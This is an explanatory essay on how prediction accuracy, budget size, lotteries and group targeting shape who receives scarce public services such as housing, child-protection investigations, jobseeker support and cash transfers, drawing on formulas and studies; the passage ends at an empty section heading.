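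The cutoff on this score, *t*, rises as places become scarcer. The height of a bell curve at a distance *x* from its average is proportional to exp(−*x*²/2). Dividing group A's height at the cutoff by group B's cancels the *t*² terms, leaving a ratio that grows as exp(*t*ρΔ). Far from the average, the share of a group above the cutoff closely follows the height of its curve, so the ratio of receipt rates also grows roughly as exp(*t*ρΔ). Because *t* multiplies ρ in the exponent, the same improvement in accuracy changes the ratio more when places are scarce.

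The table shows the exact results for two groups of equal size whose average need differs by half a standard deviation.

| People who get a place | Fidelity (ρ) | Group A receipt rate | Group B receipt rate | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 55% | 45% | 10 points | 1.2 |
| 50% | 1 | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 1.5 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 6.3% | 3.7% | 3 points | 1.7 |
| 5% | 1 | 7.4% | 2.6% | 5 points | 2.9 |

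A budget cut can shrink the absolute gap while the ratio grows, but better accuracy widens both.

The ratio grows exponentially with the cutoff, but the cutoff rises slowly as places become scarcer. It is about 1.7 when 5% of people get a place, 2.4 at 1% and 3.2 at 0.1%. With a perfect score, a fifty-fold cut in places from 5% to 0.1% only doubles the ratio, from 2.9 to 5.6. *The Accuracy Trap* warns of near-total exclusion, but at 5% group B still gets about a quarter of the places, and the ratio would not reach 10 until there was roughly one place for every 100,000 people. The size of Δ matters more. If the groups' average need differed by a full standard deviation, the ratio would already be about nine at 5%.

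Agencies often have thinner records on disadvantaged groups, which may make the score noisier for them. *The Accuracy Trap* predicts that this will widen the gap further, but that depends on where zero falls on the scale of need. Extra noise lowers ρ, which in the formula pulls a group's average score towards zero. The paper illustrates its prediction with a simulation in which both groups' averages are above zero, so extra noise for group B lowers its scores. If zero were the average of all applicants, extra noise would raise them.

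### Three tests

Moon, Tamura and Guha tested the model on one artificial population and two real ones. For each population, they gave places to a shrinking share of people, starting from the top of the ranking, and compared how often each group received one.

The simulation drew 20,000 imaginary people from two bell curves half a standard deviation apart. The second test used 37,201 case notes on 583 families whom Toronto's Children's Aid Society had worked with between 2022 and 2025. A language model judged whether each note recorded progress towards the goals in the family's service plan, and a family's risk score was the share of its notes that recorded no progress. The test compared 178 families with inner-city teams and 405 with outer-city teams. The third test used the records of 135,482 American breast cancer patients. A statistical model that did not use race predicted each patient's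 risk of dying of the disease within five years, and the researchers compared Black patients with White patients.

| Test | Ratio when 55% get a place | Ratio when 25% do | Ratio when 5% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Toronto families (inner to outer city) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Breast cancer patients (Black to White) | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The ratio grew with scarcity in the theory, the simulation and the Toronto data. The simulation was bound to agree with the theory because it used the same bell curves. The largest Toronto ratio, 2.9 when 5% of the 583 families are selected, has the weakest support because it rests on about 16 inner-city families and 13 from the outer city.

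The tests of accuracy are harder to interpret. The researchers had no better model to try, so they made the existing scores worse by adding noise according to the formula above. In the formula, noise and need both have a standard deviation of 1, but the Toronto and cancer scores run from 0 to 1 and have standard deviations of only 0.22 to 0.27. At a nominal ρ of 0.8, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6, more than twice that of the scores. *The Accuracy Trap* doesn't mention rescaling the scores first. If they weren't rescaled, a score labelled 0.8 would have a correlation of only about 0.3 with the original, and one labelled 0.95 would have a correlation of about 0.6. The curves for less accurate models in the two real datasets therefore probably show what happens when most of the ranking is destroyed, and exaggerate the effect of a modest loss of accuracy. This problem doesn't affect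 the simulation or the figures in the table, which use the scores without added noise.

Adding noise to a score also treats the original score as correct. It shows how the gap shrinks when an agency follows that score less closely, but not whether a model that predicted need better would widen or narrow the gap.

### When the gap reflects need

If Δ is a real difference in need, giving priority to the worst-off requires the wider gap. Suppose each group in the first table has 1,000 members and there are 100 places. A perfect score gives 74 places to group A and 26 to group B. A score with ρ = 0.5 gives them 63 and 37, but only about 6 of the 26 members of group B chosen by the perfect score still get a place. The other 31 of group B's places go to members who need them less. Across both groups, the average need of the people served falls from 2.1 standard deviations above the average applicant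 to 1.1. The noisier score narrows the gap between the groups by moving places away from the neediest people in both.

In the cancer data, when 5% of patients were selected, Black patients were about twice as likely as White patients to be selected (8.8% against 4.5%) and about twice as likely to die of the disease within five years (10.7% against 5.5%). If selection meant faster treatment, adding noise to equalize the selection rates would take places from Black patients, who were more likely to die of the disease.

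*The Accuracy Trap* acknowledges that its result holds whether the algorithm allocates a benefit or a burden, and that the group its model calls disadvantaged may not be the historically disadvantaged one. Its reason for concern is that Δ reflects past inequality even after developers have removed bias from the data. A ranking by need favours a group that past inequality has left in greater need, so the concern is strongest when the score measures something other than need. For example, if a model predicts contact with public agencies, and poor families have more contact for reasons unrelated to risk, a more accurate model will reproduce that difference more faithfully and widen a gap that need does not justify.

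### Replacing one housing score with another

Until August 2020, Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, used the VI-SPDAT questionnaire to prioritize homeless people for housing support. It replaced the questionnaire after its analysts found that the answers predicted later harm poorly. The new tool, the Allegheny Housing Assessment, uses county records to predict whether, in the next year, a person will go to jail, enter a hospital for a mental health or addiction problem, or visit an emergency room at least four times. It combines the predictions into a score from 1 to 10.

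*Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) compared 6,542 assessments of single adults from before and after the change. Under the questionnaire, White clients averaged higher scores than Black clients (8.4 against 7.5 on a 16-point scale). Under the new tool, Black clients averaged slightly higher scores (7.1 against 6.6). The model in *The Accuracy Trap* holds Δ fixed while ρ rises, but the new tool also changed Δ because it measured something different.

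White clients were about 1.2 times as likely as Black clients to enroll with a housing provider both before the change (17.6% against 14.5%) and after it (23.3% against 19.5%). Among clients whose priority depended on the new score, the two groups enrolled at similar rates. The remaining gap came mostly from a fallback survey. When the county has too little data on someone, a worker asks them a short set of questions, and the higher of the two scores counts. White clients were twice as likely to be surveyed (24.5% against 11.8%), partly because the county had less data on them. Among those surveyed, 30.0% of White clients and 15.4% of Black clients enrolled.

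Cheng and colleagues are cautious about this last figure. Only 399 assessments used the survey, and the racial difference was no longer statistically significant after they adjusted for factors that affect eligibility, such as chronic homelessness and veteran status. The pandemic also changed the county's housing programmes at about the same time, and enrolment rose for both groups, so the comparison does not show what the new tool would have done under greater scarcity. One of the researchers had led the tool's development. Still, the study found no sign that a more predictive score widened the gap between Black and White clients, and it suggests that auditing the score alone would not have revealed where the gap was.

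### Was human judgement ever a buffer?

*The Accuracy Trap* extends its argument from noisy scores to caseworkers. It acknowledges that their discretion can harm people in individual cases, but argues that their inconsistency also spreads places between groups and that a precise tool removes this protection. The argument holds only if the inconsistency, like the noise in the formula, is unrelated to group membership.

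The racial gap in investigations narrowed after Allegheny County's child protection office adopted an algorithm. Staff called screeners decide which reports of neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores from 1 to 20 how likely a child is to be removed from home. If the score is above 17, an investigation is usually the default and a supervisor must approve any decision not to open one. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, studied 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, screeners were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a White child. Part of that gap remained among children with the same risk score. After the tool was introduced, the gap fell by 3.3 points, or 31%,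 mostly among children with the highest scores, where the default applies.

The differences between screeners also shrank. Of the 29 who handled enough calls in both periods to compare, several had very large racial gaps before the tool, and fewer did afterwards. Screeners' discretion had been adding to the gap, and using a common score limited this among the screeners who added most. The rate at which screeners dismissed a report and a child from that family entered foster care within six months also fell, by 22% for White children and 11% for Black children. These are before-and-after comparisons, and two of the three researchers helped build the tool. The overall racial gap gradually rose again in later years, though the reduction among high-risk reports lasted.

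People may also correct a tool. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites an earlier study of the same screening tool, which found that following its predictions alone would have led to racially biased decisions and that workers reduced the bias by overriding them. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the county never meant anyone to use the tool without human judgement. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that screeners' willingness to follow the tool did not vary by race in a way that would have compounded earlier injustice. These findings are compatible, since screeners with a score can do better than screeners without one and better than the score alone.

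*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a trial in Colorado with 4,681 children, supports this reading. It randomly chose which families' risk scores child protection teams could see. The teams investigated about 30% of families whether or not they could see the score. Children whose teams could see it had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, a result just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and family income also narrowed, but by amounts that chance could explain, and only about 4% of the children were Black.

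The teams' investigation rate for the children with the highest scores hardly changed. Their notes suggest that the score, which summarizes a family's history, freed them to focus on what was new in the latest report. Grimon and Mills then calculated what would have happened if the county had investigated the top-scoring 30% and ignored its workers' judgment. The county would have investigated Hispanic and low-income children at a much higher rate than workers did without the tool, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm to those children. *The Accuracy Trap* predicts this kind of widening, but it appeared only in the calculation that excluded workers' judgment.

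Child protection is an imperfect test of the theory. An investigation can protect a child, but it can also be intrusive and traumatic for a family, so a higher rate of investigation is not clearly an advantage. The theory also describes decisions made by ranking alone, but neither office gave out a fixed number of places strictly in order of score, and the score was only one of several inputs.

### Randomizing on purpose

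An agency that wants some of the equalizing effect of noise can add chance deliberately. *The Accuracy Trap* suggests sorting people into broad bands and drawing lots within each band, or weighting a lottery by score. It also recommends that, before adopting a tool, agencies report how the ratio between groups would change at several budgets.

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) make the fullest case for randomizing in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*. They build on the philosopher John Broome, who held that people can have claims to a good, which fairness requires others to weigh even when there is not enough for everyone. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, a lottery respects both claims by giving each patient a chance. Broome thought it implausible that someone with an only slightly weaker claim should have no chance, so he favoured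 lotteries that give stronger claims better odds.

Brad Hooker, another philosopher, objected that such a lottery could give a medicine to someone who would otherwise lose a finger while another person dies without it. Jain and colleagues accept the point and propose a partial lottery, in which people with the strongest claims get places outright, those with very weak claims get none, and chance decides between people near the cutoff.

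Their other arguments do not depend on Broome. A score is an estimate, and models that are equally accurate overall can disagree about individuals, so a strict cutoff may turn someone away because of an arbitrary choice of model. If several agencies or employers use the same vendor's score, they may all reject the same people. In a simulation with three or more decision-makers who each serve 25% of applicants, randomization that reduced expected benefit by about 2% also cut the share of applicants rejected by every decision-maker by more than a fifth.

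They used Swiss unemployment records to measure how much a lottery would worsen targeting in a hypothetical programme with places for 25% of jobseekers. When all the places went to the people with the highest predicted risk, 63% of those chosen were unemployed for at least a year, compared with 44% of all jobseekers. Allocating half the places by lottery among people near the cutoff lowered the 63% figure by 0.8 percentage points. A lottery among the people on whom different versions of the model disagreed lowered it by even less in most comparisons. The loss is small partly because the predictions are too weak for fine differences between them to matter much. In simulations where claims were known exactly, the loss grew as places became scarcer.

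A lottery that reduces efficiency this little may also do little for equity between groups. The table applies several rules to the earlier example, where there are places for 5% of people and the groups' average need differs by half a standard deviation. The last column shows how many standard deviations the average need of the people served is above that of all applicants.

| Rule | Group A receipt rate | Group B receipt rate | Relative gap | Average need of people served |
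|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect score, strict order | 7.4% | 2.6% | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Half the places to the top, half by lottery near the cutoff | 7.3% | 2.7% | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Equal lottery among the top fifth | 6.7% | 3.3% | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Noisy score (ρ = 0.5), strict order | 6.3% | 3.7% | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Equal lottery among everyone | 5.0% | 5.0% | 1.0 | 0 |

The partial lottery gives more people a chance, which Broome's argument supports. But it barely changes the ratio between the groups, because people just below the cutoff are nearly as likely to come from group A as people just above it. To lower the ratio to 1.7, as the noisy score does, the agency would have to draw lots among the top 36% of applicants. The people it served would then have an average need of about 1.1, the same as with the noisy score.

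The advantage of a lottery over an inaccurate score is that the agency chooses the odds and can publish them. Jain and colleagues similarly argue that nothing ensures human inconsistency follows the strength of people's claims, and that social bias tends to concentrate the bad outcomes on people who are already marginalized.

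## Can a better algorithm make up for a smaller budget?

A ministry that cuts a programme may ask the agency to make up for the loss by choosing people more carefully. Whether that can work depends on how many of the people in greatest need, from any group, the agency already finds. If the score is perfect, the agency cannot improve it. But an ordinary score misses many of the 200 applicants in high need at any budget, so a better one could recover some of the loss.

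### How many of the 200 does the agency find?

A formula from Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, answers this for a simple case. An agency wants to reach the worst-off share of a population, β, and has places for a share α. It predicts how well each person will fare and gives places to those with the worst predictions. If people's outcomes and the prediction errors both follow bell curves, and the errors are unrelated to the predictions, then

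share of the worst-off found = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); ρ) / β

Here Φ⁻¹(α) is the cutoff for getting a place, the point on a standard bell curve with a share α of the area to its left. Φ⁻¹(β) is likewise the cutoff for being among the worst-off. Φ₂ is the probability that a person falls below both cutoffs when predictions and outcomes have a correlation of ρ. R², the square of ρ, is the share of the variation in people's outcomes that the predictions explain.

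In the running example, 200 of the 1,000 applicants are in high need, so β is 0.2. With 200 places, α is also 0.2. If R² is 0.25, ρ is 0.5 and the probability that an applicant falls below both cutoffs is 0.087, so the agency finds about 87 of the 200 people in high need, or 44%. The table gives the number for other scores and for half as many places.

| R² of the score | High-need people found with 200 places | With 100 places |
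|---|---|---|
| 0 (same as drawing lots) | 40 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 87 | 51 |
| 0.50 | 114 | 70 |
| 0.75 | 142 | 87 |
| 1 (perfect) | 200 | 100 |

When the score explains a quarter of the variation in people's need (R² of 0.25), halving the places cuts the number of people found from 87 to 51. To get back to 87, the agency would have to triple R² to about 0.75. Perfect prediction would find 100, only 13 more than the agency found before the cut with a mediocre score. If the ministry had left fewer than 87 places, no algorithm could have made up the loss.

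As with the training programme cut to 50 places, the cut makes this programme look better targeted, because the share of places going to people in high need rises from 44% to 51%.

Real systems are far below 0.75. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues write that most current systems explain about 20% of the variation. If an agency raised R² from 0.15 to 0.25, a large improvement for such a system, the formula implies that it could find as many high-need people with about 163 places as it used to find with 200. The improvement would therefore offset a cut in places of a little under a fifth.

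The formula counts only how many of the worst-off get a place. It ignores whether the very neediest of the 200 are reached first, and any benefit to people in medium need. It suits programmes where a place means a caseworker's review, and where reviewing someone who turns out not to need help does no harm.

### What is one more place worth?

Ministries usually consider smaller changes than halving a programme. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Perdomo, 2024) proposes comparing such changes with the prediction-access ratio, which is the gain from a small increase in capacity divided by the gain from a small improvement in prediction. If the ratio is above 1, the extra capacity does more good.

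In the running example, with 200 places and an R² of 0.25, adding ten places would find about three more people in high need, while raising R² by one percentage point would find about one more. If we treat these as equal steps, since each is one percentage point, the ratio of the gains is 2.7. With 100 places, ten more would find about four more people and a one-point rise in R² would find less than one, so the ratio is 5.2. The ratio is higher with 100 places because the next person on the list is more likely to be in high need, and a slightly better ranking applies to fewer places.

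Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues proved that the ratio for small steps is at least 1 whenever R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, the target group is between 3% and 50% of the population, and there are no more places than people in the target group. The ratio becomes extremely large when places are very scarce.

Perdomo's original result is about total benefit rather than the number of worst-off people found. If people's gains from a service follow a bell curve, the ratio is the square root of R², divided by the share of people served. For a programme that serves 2% of people using a score that explains 4% of the variation in gains, the ratio is 0.2/0.02, or 10. For outcomes that either happen or don't, such as finding a job, the ratio is almost always higher.

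The choice between adding places and improving prediction also depends on their costs. The agency should add places if their cost, relative to the cost of better prediction, is below the ratio. Suppose ten places cost four times as much as a point of R². With 200 places the ratio is 2.7, so the agency should spend on the score. With 100 places it is 5.2, so the same money would do more if the agency used it to restore places. Perdomo uses this rule to define a score as "good enough" when further spending on it does less good than spending on something else.

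The agency may be unable to add places because the ministry fixes their number. It can then improve only the score, and doing so is still worthwhile. That is a reason for the agency to invest in prediction, but it does not justify the ministry's decision to cut places.

Perdomo limits the argument to services that benefit most people who get them, which rules out things like invasive medical tests, where a wrong choice causes harm. Planners also need to know their costs. The argument also depends on the agency being able to predict how much each person would gain, which is hard to do, as Das argued about homelessness records.

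### Why the first and last improvements pay most

Better prediction does help more than a bigger budget when predictions are very poor or nearly perfect. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues call prediction a "first and last-mile effort". In the running example with 200 places, going from no prediction to an R² of 0.01 raises the number of high-need people found from 40 to 48. Going from 0.25 to 0.26 adds about one person, and going from 0.99 to 1 adds about 11.

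The early gain is large because R² is the square of the correlation. A score that explains only 1% of the variation in need already has a correlation of 0.1 with need, which is enough to move a noticeable number of people up the list. Doubling the correlation then requires quadrupling R².

At the other end, the agency has nearly enough information to pick exactly the right 200 people, and its remaining mistakes are all close to the cutoff. The number of mistakes is roughly proportional to the square root of the unexplained variation, so cutting that variation from 4% to 1% halves the mistakes, and removing the last 1% eliminates the rest.

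This last gain exists only when the number of places matches the number of people the agency is looking for. With 100 places for 200 people in high need, a score with an R² of 0.99 already gives every place to someone in high need, so a perfect score would do no better. A budget cut therefore removes one of the two situations in which better prediction is most valuable. The other remains after a cut, because an agency that still chooses at random gains a lot from even a crude score, provided it has places to give out.

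### Jobseekers in Germany

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues tested the theory on German labour market records, which do not follow a bell curve. Employment offices in many countries try to identify people who will be out of work for a long time so they can offer help early. The data cover 553,980 unemployment spells among 274,515 jobseekers, all beginning between 2010 and 2015. German law sets the threshold for long-term unemployment at a year, and about 15% of the spells lasted that long. The researchers trained a model on the early years to predict the length of a spell, then tested it on spells that began in 2015.

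The model explained 15% of the variation (an R² of 0.15). An office that used it to pick 10% of jobseekers would have found 28% of the future long-term unemployed, and picking 25% would have found 56%. With the same R², the bell-curve formula gives about 23% and 47%, so it somewhat underestimated the model's performance. But the overall pattern held. With this model, adding capacity did more than improving prediction over a wide range of programme sizes, and the advantage was greatest for small programmes. When the researchers replaced the model with random choice, improving prediction did more than adding capacity once the office could see at least 10% of jobseekers.

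Imperfect prediction also increases the number of places an office needs. To find three quarters of its target group, an office needed places for a share of the population about 25 percentage points larger than the group's own share. For example, the long-term unemployed make up 15% of jobseekers, and finding three quarters of them means seeing roughly 40% of all jobseekers.

The researchers also compared the model with a decision tree only four questions deep, which fits on a sheet of paper and is easy for caseworkers to explain. The tree predicted slightly less well and found 1% to 8% fewer of the high-risk jobseekers, depending on the size of the programme. An office could make up the difference by seeing a few more people.

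In a follow-up paper, *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026) examined which data were worth having. They used a newer sample of German records and sorted the information on jobseekers into five groups, from basic demographic facts to long employment histories. Most of the benefit came from one group, jobseekers' past dealings with the employment agency. The researchers did not know what each kind of data would cost, so for illustration they assumed that each group cost as much as five percentage points of capacity. At that price, the best plan was to buy the most informative data early, so that jobseekers were not chosen at random, and then to spend on capacity.

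### Cash for poor households in Ethiopia

The same paper shows that the conclusion can reverse when success is defined differently. Many countries give cash to poor households without knowing their incomes, so officials ask households a short list of questions and a model estimates poverty from the answers. These surveys cost money, so the registers of surveyed households are incomplete, and the median register in low- and middle-income countries covers 21% of households.

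Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues simulated such a programme with a 2015 survey of 4,694 Ethiopian households, about a third of them below the international poverty line. They priced a survey at $13 and a transfer at $100, both adjusted for local prices. The planner could spend on surveying more households or on giving transfers to more of them.

The first measure of success was the number of poor households that got a transfer. Paying one more percentage point of households raised this number far more than surveying one more point, but it also cost about eight times as much. For a programme with data on 20% of households and money to pay 5%, the larger benefit offset the higher cost, and the planner was already dividing the budget well. As the budget grew, the best plan was to expand surveys and transfers together.

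Then they switched to a measure common in development economics, in which an extra dollar is worth more to a poorer household. With the setting they chose, a small extra sum is worth about eight times as much to a household that consumes half as much. The households, prices and surveys stayed the same, but it now mattered which poor households got the money, and the best plan was to spend much of the initial budget on surveys.

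Counting the 200 people in the running example as equally needy therefore makes places look more valuable relative to prediction. If helping the neediest few matters much more than helping the rest, a good score makes up for more of the loss from a budget cut, because the agency can at least still serve those few.

The planner could also choose the size of each payment. With the share of households surveyed fixed at 20%, the policy that did the most good switched sharply as the budget grew, from large transfers to a few people to smaller transfers to many. That sharp switch disappeared when the planner could also choose how many households to survey.

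### Does the agency need to rank individuals?

Instead of improving its scores or adding places, an agency could stop scoring people and choose whole schools or neighbourhoods.

Suppose an agency has money for 100 places, and scoring everyone would use up a fifth of it. The agency could score everyone and serve 80 people, all of whom need a place, or skip the scoring and give all 100 places to its poorest neighbourhood. The neighbourhood approach helps more people in need if fewer than 20 of its places go to people who don't need one.

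Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2024), in *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low*, turned this into a general model. People belong to units such as schools or hospitals, and the average need in each unit is known and free. A programme raises each recipient's welfare by a fixed amount, except that people who are already near the top gain less. In the simplest version, the units are spread evenly around an average and everyone in a chosen unit is treated. Choosing units is then guaranteed to do at least as well as choosing individuals if the share of the budget that prediction uses up is at least

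m × (1 − g × (1 − b))

where m is the average share of people who would not get the full benefit, g measures from 0 to 1 how unequal the units are, and b is the budget as a share of what it would cost to treat everyone. Take m as 0.5. If the units are very unequal (g = 0.8) and the budget covers a tenth of the population, choosing units wins once prediction costs 14% of the budget. If the budget covers half the population, the threshold is 30%. If the units are similar (g = 0.2) and the budget covers a tenth, it is 41%.

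A budget cut thus makes group targeting more attractive. The threshold falls because the agency can limit itself to the worst-off units, and if the price of prediction is fixed, it takes a larger share of the smaller budget.

Shirali and colleagues illustrated this with census data on school districts, using household income as a stand-in for welfare. They assumed that prediction would cost 20% of the budget and that there was money to treat half the districts. Choosing districts worked better than choosing individuals in the Los Angeles area and New York State, where the districts were very unequal. The reverse was true in Utah, where inequality between districts was about a quarter of that in New York.

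These results depend on local staff. In the illustrations, schools gave nothing to the best-off 30% of their own pupils and made almost no mistakes in identifying them. This is a kind of individual targeting by people who know the pupils, and the model does not include its cost.

### The Wisconsin early warning system

The best evidence for choosing groups comes from Wisconsin's public schools. In 2012 the state launched the Dropout Early Warning System, which uses more than 40 facts about pupils and their schools to estimate the probability that each pupil in grades 5 to 8 will finish high school on time. It labels each pupil as low, moderate or high risk. Counsellors use the labels mainly to decide whom to help first when a new class enters high school.

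*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examines nearly a decade of its predictions. The ranking was reasonably accurate. Nearly 97% of pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, against fewer than 70% of those labelled high-risk. Given a random pupil who graduated on time and a random one who did not, the system would rank them correctly about 80% of the time.

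It is less clear whether the labels helped anybody. The researchers compared pupils whose scores fell just on either side of the line for a high-risk label. These pupils were nearly identical, so any difference in their graduation rates should show the effect of the label. Pupils just inside the high-risk group were about 5 percentage points more likely to graduate on time. That would be a big effect, similar to moving from a school with a below-average graduation rate to one well above average. But only 1,888 pupils were close enough to the line to be included, and the plausible range was from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 12. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools may have lacked the guidance and resources to do much with the labels, in which case more accurate labels would not have helped either.

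They then found that the state would lose very little by using only information about schools and districts, such as size, budget and average income. Wisconsin is so segregated that, within a given school, test scores and other individual facts add little to predictions of who will graduate. A tenth of the state's dropouts came from five schools. Individual data made the predictions slightly more accurate, but mostly by sorting pupils who were all at enough risk to benefit from help. If help works equally well for any pupil who is not already very likely to graduate, as Perdomo and colleagues assume, this finer sorting does not change the number of graduates. They also found that individual risk scores would put White pupils ahead of non-White pupils with the same real risk.

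Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that using data on whole schools also "provides a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". A state that knows which five schools have the most dropouts can fund those schools. The researchers think the finding may hold in similar Midwestern states, but they warn against applying it to places like New York City without further study, because the result depends on at-risk pupils being concentrated in particular schools.

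### How much does an agency need to know about each group?

Even choosing between groups takes some measurement, but perhaps not much. In *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates*, Casacuberta and Hardt (2026) consider a planner who can treat only some of M groups and wants to choose those that would benefit most. The usual approach is to estimate the effect in every group to within a small error ε, which takes a trial with a number of participants proportional to M/ε². They prove that a number proportional to M/ε is normally enough to get within ε of the best possible total benefit. With 20 groups and an ε of 0.1, this reduces the trial from 2,000 participants to 200, ignoring constants.

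A group whose benefit is far above or below the cutoff is easy to place even with a rough estimate. Groups near the cutoff are hard to tell apart, but their benefits are nearly equal, so choosing the wrong one loses little. Mistakes matter more when many groups are a moderate distance from the cutoff, where a rough estimate can still misplace them and their benefits differ enough for the mistakes to add up. Casacuberta and Hardt checked for this pattern in data from five real trials in education, health, employment and economic development. In all five, a small sample gave a nearly optimal choice at all but a few budgets, and slightly raising or lowering those budgets fixed the problem.

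Jacobsen and Kohli (2026) added a privacy requirement in *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation*, because receiving an anti-poverty benefit can reveal to neighbours that a person is poor. They found that strong privacy protection hardly changed whether group or individual targeting worked better. Group targeting worked better when budgets were small, data was expensive, inequality was high and individual welfare was hard to predict, much as in the model of Shirali, Abebe and Hardt.

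### Giving a little to everyone

The simplest way to avoid prediction is to give everyone the same amount, which is possible with money but not with shelter beds. Suppose the running example were a cash programme with enough money for 200 grants of $100. If the agency divides the money equally among 1,000 applicants, each gets $20, and the 200 people in high need get $4,000 in total. If it instead gives $100 to the 200 people with the highest scores, and R² is 0.25, 87 of the people in high need get a grant, for a total of $8,700. The high-need group gets more than twice as much money, although 113 of its members get nothing and 113 people in less need get $100.

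Using data from Indonesia and Peru, Hanna and Olken concluded in *Universal Basic Incomes vs. Targeted Transfers* that targeted transfers may improve welfare substantially more than universal ones, because the same budget delivers much more to the poor. This holds even with the errors of the models used to estimate poverty. But targeting more often treats people in the same circumstances differently, and it works like a tax on households that lose the benefit as their consumption rises. For cash at least, a mediocre score can be much better than none, which is another example of the first-mile effect.

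### Where individual ranking clearly wins

Eviction outreach in St. Louis is the strongest counterexample to the case for choosing groups. Outreach workers there go door to door to tell tenants about help that could keep them in their homes. They could visit every rental property in the neighbourhoods with the most evictions, or only the properties a model rates as high-risk.

Mashiat, Fowler and Das (2025), in *Who Pays the RENT?*, simulated visits by risk score and visits by neighbourhood. They used court records and risk scores for 26,770 properties in the city and the surrounding county, and counted the cost of each visit and of travel between neighbourhoods. In one county scenario, the budget was just enough to visit every property in three neighbourhoods, and they assumed that a visit cut the risk of eviction by 30%. Visiting by risk score prevented an expected 67 evictions, compared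 with 12 for visiting by neighbourhood.

The score was far from accurate, but even a weak score can prevent many wasted visits when the event it predicts is rare. In the county, about a quarter of the properties it rated high-risk had an eviction in the following three months, compared with only 0.5% of the others, so a visit to a high-risk property was about 50 times as likely to reach a tenant facing eviction. In the city the rates were 7.8% and 0.8%, a ratio of about ten.

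Mashiat and colleagues give two reasons why the model of Shirali, Abebe and Hardt does not predict the opposite result for St. Louis, even though the city is one of the most segregated in the United States. First, staff who treat a whole unit in the model know whom to skip, but canvassers who cover a whole neighbourhood knock on every door and spend most of their time on people who are not at risk. Second, segregation by race and income does not mean that eviction risk is equally concentrated. When the researchers compared the real map with simulated cities, they found high-risk properties spread over many more neighbourhoods than they had expected.

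Nobody ran this as a trial, the 30% effect is an assumption, and the costs cover visits and travel but not building the score. The advantage also depends on what the scores are compared with. In an earlier simulation of eviction outreach, *Beyond Eviction Prediction* (2024), workers using risk scores reached only 8.5% more eviction-prone properties than workers going by neighbourhood in the same time, though they reached 28% more than workers who went to buildings with recent evictions.

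Mashiat and colleagues found one case in which individual targeting was not clearly better. The budget was small, travel between neighbourhoods was very expensive, and workers had to visit the riskiest properties first, wherever they were, so much of the budget went on travel. When workers could instead visit all the high-risk properties in one neighbourhood before moving on, individual targeting was clearly better again. Following a strict order of need costs more when people in need are far apart, and that cost takes up a larger share of a small budget.

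Scores like those in St. Louis are cheap because the court records already exist. Other scores improve only as staff observe people for longer, which delays help. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe, 2025) models a planner who learns more about each person over time, while some people are evicted or drop out of school. Those at the highest risk tend to be evicted or drop out first, and they are also the easiest to identify. The people who remain are harder to rank, so the ranking can get worse even as each individual prediction improves. The best time to act is earlier when people's risks are very unequal, and also when the budget is large. A planner with few places has more reason to wait, but will lose some of the people who needed help most.

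## How much efficiency does an equity rule cost?

Visiting the riskiest properties first prevented the most evictions in the St. Louis simulation, but a city might also want every neighbourhood to get its share of visits. Some visits would then go to tenants at lower risk, and the programme would prevent fewer evictions. The size of the loss depends on the rule, the data and the budget. Researchers have reported losses ranging from almost none of the benefit to almost all of it.

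### The price of fairness

The usual measure comes from Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*. One of their examples is the US Federal Aviation Administration, which allocates take-off and landing slots. Researchers had designed schedules that would greatly reduce the total cost of delays, but most went unused, apparently because some airlines would have done worse than before. To measure what a fairer schedule gives up, Bertsimas and colleagues define

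price of fairness = (SYSTEM − FAIR) / SYSTEM

SYSTEM is the largest total benefit that any allocation could produce, and FAIR is the total benefit under the allocation that the equity rule requires. A price of 0.1 means that FAIR is 10% lower than SYSTEM.

Suppose an agency has 100 places to divide between two districts and wants to reach as many people in need as possible. Because its records are better in the north, 60% of places there go to someone in need, compared with 40% in the south. If the agency puts all the places in the north, it reaches 60 people in need. If a rule requires an equal split, it reaches 30 in the north and 20 in the south, which is 10 fewer in total, a loss of 17%. If a rule instead requires it to reach the same number of people in need in each district, it has to put 40 places in the north and 60 in the south. It then reaches 24 in each, or 48 in total, a loss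 of 20%.

Bertsimas and colleagues study two rules. Max-min fairness makes the smallest benefit that any group receives as large as possible, which in this example means reaching equal numbers of people in the north and south. Proportional fairness moves a place from one group to another only if the first group's benefit falls by a smaller percentage than the second group's rises, which here means splitting the budget equally. They proved upper limits on the efficiency lost under each rule. If two groups would each benefit equally from having the whole budget, the loss is at most 11% under max-min fairness and about 9% under proportional fairness. The limits rise with the number of groups, and rise faster for max-min fairness. The loss in the example can exceed these limits because the whole budget would reach 60 people in the north but only 40 in the south.

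### Four public programmes

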